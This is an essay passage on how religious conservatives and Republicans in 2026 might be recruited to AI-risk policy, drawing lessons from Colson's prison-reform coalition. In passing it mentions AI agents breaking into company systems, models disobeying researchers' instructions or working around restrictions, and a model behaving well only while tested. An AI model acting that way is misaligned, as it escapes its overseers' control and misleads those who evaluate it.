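Prison reform gave Republicans a chance to vote for less government. Most proposals on AI risk would give government more to do, such as testing models, setting rules for companies and punishing those that break them. In 2015 Dagan and Teles doubted that campaigners on issues that call for more regulation could repeat the prison reformers' success. If they were right, campaigners on AI would gain little from copying the rest of Colson's approach.

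### Asking conservatives for more government

Dagan and Teles described a Republican Party that had become "increasingly anti-statist". Republicans have since become more willing to use the law against big companies, especially technology companies. About half the states, most of them Republican, now require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025. Religious conservatives campaigned for these laws, and few Republican legislators objected that the laws expanded government.

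A conservative can oppose the AI industry without asking for any new rule, by defending the laws that states already have. The industry's allies want Washington to overrule the states. *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group, bought advertisements urging Congress to pass a single federal standard that would override state AI laws. But an argument for states' rights protects only what states choose to do. It gives no reason to want federal testing of advanced models, and someone who held it strictly would oppose that too.

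The language of family and corporate power goes further, because it presents companies as able to threaten people's freedom much as governments can. The Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of conservative groups, parents and technologists, launched in March 2026 using this language. In its announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, its chairman, Tim Estes, accused the industry of treating families as "fodder for tech billionaire's AI dreams". The same complaint fits loss of control fairly well, since a company that builds an AI system it cannot stop puts people at risk without asking them.

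Anger at companies does not always produce a policy, though. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) describes three camps, including the Skeptics, who come mainly from the religious and populist right. He finds their proposals sometimes vague, especially on jobs, where the possible remedies are awkward for Republicans. The Skeptics are more specific about keeping minors away from chatbots and limiting data centre construction.

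The best evidence against Dagan and Teles is the May 2026 letter from Trump's allies, which asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. Requiring the government's permission to sell a product is among the most intrusive business regulations, yet two of the signatories were Tea Party veterans. Some congressional Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York, have also said that Congress has a legitimate role in regulating AI.

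Signing a letter is politically easier than casting a vote, and none of these people has yet had to defend a federal testing agency and its budget in a primary. The objection about regulation therefore still has some force, but it no longer rules the cause out. Conservatives will probably find it easier to support a rule that covers a handful of very large companies, requires tests for specific dangers and leaves states free to do more. They would still resist a broad new agency or taxes to support displaced workers.

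### Powerful opponents inside the party

No major Republican interest opposed prison reform, but the opponents of action on AI risk include the president. Nicastro reports that on September 14, 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT" and called AI risk a "HOAX". The same day, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described Trump as "all gas, no brakes" and federal agreement on AI that year as almost unimaginable.

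Trump's tone then softened. In October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. After talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. On November 19, however, he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he granted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, Bloomberg reported. Both conservatives who want testing and their opponents can now quote the president in support.

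Republicans in Congress have split. Some followed Trump in attacking guardrails, according to *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026). More than a dozen others told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described loss of control almost exactly, as machines that do not share human values and "no longer work for us". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House and a Southern Baptist, defended the president, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. By October, Hawley's campaign against AI was exposing the split further, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for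 Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which cites Politico.

The AI industry has also used political spending to gain influence in the Republican Party. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded mainly by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light regulation. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the network's Republican arm accounted for more than three-quarters of AI committees' spending on Texas congressional races up to mid-March, and that the network had spent only on Republicans there. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that Meta gave $45 million to a committee that seems to favour Republicans.

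Leading the Future also pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida. Public First Action, a group that wants stronger rules, featured Donalds alongside Hawley and two other senators in a $15 million campaign for Republicans who have backed guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Because both sides are courting Donalds, he has little reason to commit to either.

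Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the midterm elections. That total includes Anthropic's money, which went to the side that wants regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that committees favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million on candidates, while those favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The industry's allies lost all three competitive general-election races they entered, but this is only limited good news for religious conservatives because most of the safety network's own Republicans lost too. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that day, so the results are weak evidence of how Republican voters judge a candidate on AI.

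Competition with China gives all these opponents a common argument. Nicastro calls "beat China" the White House's "master rationale". Estes replies that America cannot win by copying China's values, which is a good defense of children's privacy but does not address speed. A more direct reply, on loss of control, is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it cannot control. That persuades only people who already think the danger is real, and it leaves open what to do if China builds the machine anyway. An agreement with China would help, but churches cannot check whether a foreign laboratory is complying with it.

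AI most clearly fails to meet the condition that reformers face no powerful opponent. The AI industry is divided, so the opposition is less solid than energy companies' resistance to "creation care" was. Nicastro reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. But George W. Bush signed the main bills of Colson's allies, while anyone following them on AI may need to win over or outlast a president of their own party.

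### A public that worries about other things

Prison reform became possible once voters stopped thinking about crime. AI regulation would need voters to think about AI more, and public opinion has moved that way. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, that in a poll for the Alliance for a Better Future, 83 per cent of voters were concerned about the development of AI and 81 per cent supported guardrails to protect consumers and children. Votes are better evidence, because the Alliance had an interest in high figures and hardly anyone opposes protecting children. Gage reports that in November the industry's side lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, in ten states, and that 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

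Public concern about AI gives politicians a reason to act, but they can satisfy it without addressing loss of control. A person who votes against a data centre may be thinking of electricity bills, water or noise. In September, days after Anthropic's staff warned of extinction, the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centres and recessed until after the election.

The issue could also become partisan. Two liberal groups campaigned over AI against eleven candidates (counting one senator twice), all but one of them Republicans, and all eleven lost. If Republicans conclude that Democrats are using concern about AI against them, a pastor who raises it will face the suspicion that Colson met in Memphis in the 1970s. Prison reform largely avoided this because liberals were content to let conservatives lead.

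### Messengers and the people they have met

Several conservatives who warn about AI have the party record that Dagan and Teles consider essential. Amy Kremer led a Tea Party group and helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who founded the Alliance for Secure AI, ran campaigns for Senator John Cornyn and two Texas congressmen, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*. Nobody could easily dismiss either as a moderate. But neither has a story like that of Colson, whose time in prison gave him knowledge that his audience lacked.

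The people with such stories are engineers. Jacob Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic in September because he believed it was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Monte (2026), in *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, told readers of Baptist News Global to read his reason slowly. Coxon gave up a lucrative job, so he is harder to accuse of selling something, but he has no standing among conservatives. Colson combined inside knowledge, political loyalty and religious authority. On AI these belong to different people, so the condition is only half met.

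Joe Allen, a writer known from Bannon's programme, may be the most fluent of the conservative messengers. According to Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he told a hard-right audience in Dallas on September 9 that data centres were incubating "algorithmic immigrants", which had "already broken out and invaded other companies". The phrase presents a technical idea as something the audience already feared. It also relies on hostility to immigrants, so a pastor with immigrants in the congregation, or a Catholic who agrees with Pope Leo about migrants, could not repeat it.

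Prison ministry gave ordinary churchgoers repeated contact with prisoners. They can similarly hear from bereaved parents about AI's harm to children. The Alliance for a Better Future started its campaign with a video of parents testifying to Congress. According to the coalition's launch announcement, chatbots had coached some of the parents' children to suicide. Workers who have lost their jobs are also easy to find, and Steinhauser's group runs a website that tracks job cuts in which AI played a part.

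Loss of control has no comparable victims. The closest are people at companies whose systems AI agents have broken into, and researchers who have watched a model do what they had told it not to do. Their experience is alarming, but a congregation cannot grieve with them as it can with Megan Garcia. Volunteers also cannot visit an unreleased model every week for a year. Researchers could show groups of pastors a live model working around its restrictions, which might be a partial substitute. But nobody seems to have tested whether such demonstrations change minds, and they do not create the friendships that made prison volunteers keep going back.

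### From a moral claim to a bill

Colson's remark that no prison sentence should include sexual assault pointed to a specific law, and so does "Companies should not sell children a chatbot that seduces them."

Religious conservatives could adopt a similar sentence about loss of control, though they have not yet settled on one. The Southern Baptist principles of 2019 denied that people may hand AI the authority God gave to humans. One could infer that nobody should build a machine without being able to show that they can stop it. That supports requiring a company to prove to an outside examiner that its controls work before it releases a powerful model or uses it internally. An atheist could accept this rule, and a believer would have an additional reason to support it.

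Such a rule would be harder to apply than a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Anyone can check whether a company asks for a user's age, but researchers disagree about what would prove that a model is under control, and a model might behave well only while someone is testing it. Dagan and Teles note that the prison reformers chose issues based more on their "emotional and political resonance" than on the usual standards of policy analysis. On AI, the same approach could produce a resonant law with a weak test, which might reassure people without making them safer. Someone still has to connect the existing moral claim to a test that works.

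### Whether concern for children leads further

Campaigners often assume that parents who first worry about chatbots will come to worry about superintelligence. The prison case offers some support for this. Dagan and Teles think the campaign against prison rape mattered politically in the long term because it appealed to evangelicals and cast prisons in a bad light. Some of the religious groups that joined it went on to support changes to cocaine sentences, a harder cause.

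A few groups have made a similar move on AI. The Institute for Family Studies signed the September 2026 letter on existential risk, as did Common Sense Media, a secular organisation best known for advising parents on films and apps. The letter, as published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a plausible reason for the move. It says that companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust "by releasing products that endanger users", and concludes that they cannot set their own safety rules for advanced models. Someone who watched a company ignore warnings about suicidal teenagers has grounds to doubt its assurances about a more dangerous system. Bannon reached the same position through his worries about jobs, and told Axios that the letter on mandatory testing "takes us next level".

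Most child safety groups have not followed. The Alliance for a Better Future grew out of earlier fights over children's online safety, and its policy council has members from nine organisations. The five named in its announcement are the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Heritage Foundation, the American Principles Project and the Institute for Family Studies. Of these, only the Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter. Hawley does not fit the pattern either, since his testing bill came before his bill on companions.

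Others argue that concern about catastrophe competes with concern about present harms. In CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, Benjamin Jensen, a defence scholar, uses the pope's encyclical to argue that Washington's obsession with a "hypothetical doomsday" distracts it from harms already under way, such as lost skills, surveillance and propaganda. He shows that both concerns exist, but not that either has taken money or hearings from the other. The summer's incidents have also made it harder to call loss of control science fiction. Still, his essay is evidence that an intelligent reader can use a religious text to argue against focusing on that risk as easily as for it.

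A bargain in Congress is a more practical danger. The White House wants to override most state AI laws, and its March 2026 framework also called for measures to protect children. Congress could combine the two, giving family groups a law on chatbots while taking away states' power over advanced models. A group that cares only about children might reasonably accept. The September letter warned senators against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones, but that warning will only persuade groups that care about both children and advanced models.

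The evidence so far suggests that concern about AI's effects on children leads to concern about losing control of AI when someone connects the two. The Institute for Family Studies was already working alongside AI safety groups. There is no sign yet of the same shift among ordinary churchgoers, but no poll has followed the same people long enough to detect it.

### Funders and borrowed language

AI campaigners have much more money than the prison reformers had, but accepting it is more likely to draw attention. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) explains that the group has separate committees for Republicans and Democrats. This lets each committee use its own party's language. Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, which had given $20 million by June and $40 million by November. Anthropic sells the products that the new rules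 would cover, whereas Pew had nothing to gain from shorter sentences.

Conservative critics have exploited this. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) disputes the independence of organisations that warn about AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, which organised the May letter, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. The article quotes the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, as saying that the movement hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". Administration officials have also vilified effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, once paid for Pat Nolan's assistant, but that grant seems to have caused no such trouble.

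Dagan and Teles stress that the groups Pew supported already existed and had conservative backing. If the Examiner is right, the money for Humans First came before the group and its conservative backing. The Institute for Family Studies is in a better position, because it had a record on marriage and children before AI became a political issue. Advocates on AI risk therefore have funding that prison reformers lacked, but they don't have the same trust among conservatives.

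Critics also object on ethical grounds that secular groups are using a religion they don't believe in to sway votes. Some evidence fits this charge, since the spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation said openly that faith leaders help its mission because they can reach members of Congress. A campaigner who quotes Genesis only because it tests well misleads the audience about why he holds his view and treats their faith as a weakness to exploit.

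Believers have their own reasons for speaking about AI, and many held them before anyone offered help, so it is condescending to suppose they speak only because a secular group wants them to. John Litzler, who directs public policy for a Texas Baptist convention, answered the case for rapid AI growth with Jesus's question about gaining the world and losing one's soul, Chow reports. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student who interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology, found that many resented the rush to push AI through without them. Michael Toscano thinks AI developed without religious wisdom is bound to be bad for people.

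A fair test of a partnership is whether the religious partner can say no to its funder. Colson and Nolan took liberal money and kept views on abortion that their funders presumably disliked. Religious conservatives on AI will want things that some of their allies do not, such as a permanent bar on legal rights for machines, and they may decide that a particular testing bill gives government too much power. A funder is supporting the partner's own cause, rather than paying for a spokesman, if it would keep giving despite such disagreements and lets the grant be public. Dagan and Teles attribute the prison reformers' effectiveness to a commitment that was "something beyond calculation and strategy", so advocates who only repeat a funder's views would probably be ineffective as well as dishonest.

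### Decades then, months now

The Texas reforms of 2007 came thirty-one years after the founding of Prison Fellowship, and if Coxon is right, a similar effort on AI has only about four years. But conservative work on AI has grown quickly. Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*, calls it a "virtually non-existent domain until quite recently", and describes a group chat that formed in the summer of 2025 to fight preemption. Less than a year later, its members had helped to start a coalition with a budget of at least eight figures. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) treated the launch as a sign of Republican infighting that the White House would have to manage.

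They moved faster than Colson because they did not have to build organisations or earn trust from nothing. Alarming events can also change opinion faster than a slow fall in crime did. But opinion that changes quickly may also reverse quickly. Ron DeSantis turned against the First Step Act within five years, and AI campaigners have not yet been through a setback that would show which of them will stay. This condition is unmet because it requires a long apprenticeship, which neither money nor urgency can supply.

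### What follows for hiring and outreach

Nobody has tested how best to recruit religious conservatives into AI policy, so the advice here is inference from the prison case and from the situation in late 2026.

Organisations that work on AI risk should look first for people whom religious conservatives already trust, and teach them AI policy. Nolan learned sentencing law on the job, and someone who has spent ten years at a state family policy group or a denomination's public policy office could learn how model testing works. The best candidates would have worked on other conservative causes before AI became fashionable, and would be willing to contradict their employer. Hiring a Republican consultant with no such record would confirm the charge that these organisations are paying for political cover.

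The field is so small that a few appointments could matter. Littlejohn thought it had room for "at least a couple dozen" people, so ten more would enlarge it by nearly half. But candidates for these jobs will have other offers. The America First Policy Institute (2025), which supports Trump's approach, announced a $10 million, three-year programme on winning the AI race, and a young conservative might prefer to work there.

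Most of these people should probably work inside conservative and religious institutions instead of joining AI safety groups. A Southern Baptist agency with one full-time expert on advanced AI could answer a senator's question about testing, which it cannot do from the denomination's published statements alone. AI safety groups could then draft bills, explain the evidence and let others take the credit, as Pew did in criminal justice reform. The first donor should be a conservative if one can be found, as Tim Dunn was in Texas, and it is best to avoid money from AI companies even when it comes without conditions.

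Recruiters also need to know what a group wants. The Alliance for a Better Future presents itself as a campaign for safeguards, but Gage calls it a "pro-AI group" allied with Leading the Future and says it spent money on three losing Republican Senate candidates. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the group's phrase "pro-innovation" may have misled Gage. Anyone thinking of joining or funding the group should ask which laws on advanced models it would support.

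Pastors are good people to approach first, because their congregations are already asking them about AI. A useful first meeting might include a pastor, a researcher who shares the pastor's faith, and a parent who has dealt with a harmful chatbot. The researcher should explain how the parent's experience is and isn't relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, since people who feel tricked into a larger cause tend to leave it.

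State politics may offer more than Congress for now. Nicastro counts two Republican governors, DeSantis in Florida and Spencer Cox in Utah, among the sceptics. If a conservative state required independent tests of advanced models and its economy did not suffer, it could set an example for other states, as Texas did on prison reform. Candidates are easier to persuade before they have taken a position. In 2010 the Constitution Project, a group founded by the liberal activist Virginia Sloan, wrote to Republican candidates for governor, warning them against tough-on-crime rhetoric and offering technical help. Nolan and David Keene endorsed the letter. People the candidates respect could send a similar letter on AI before the next primaries.
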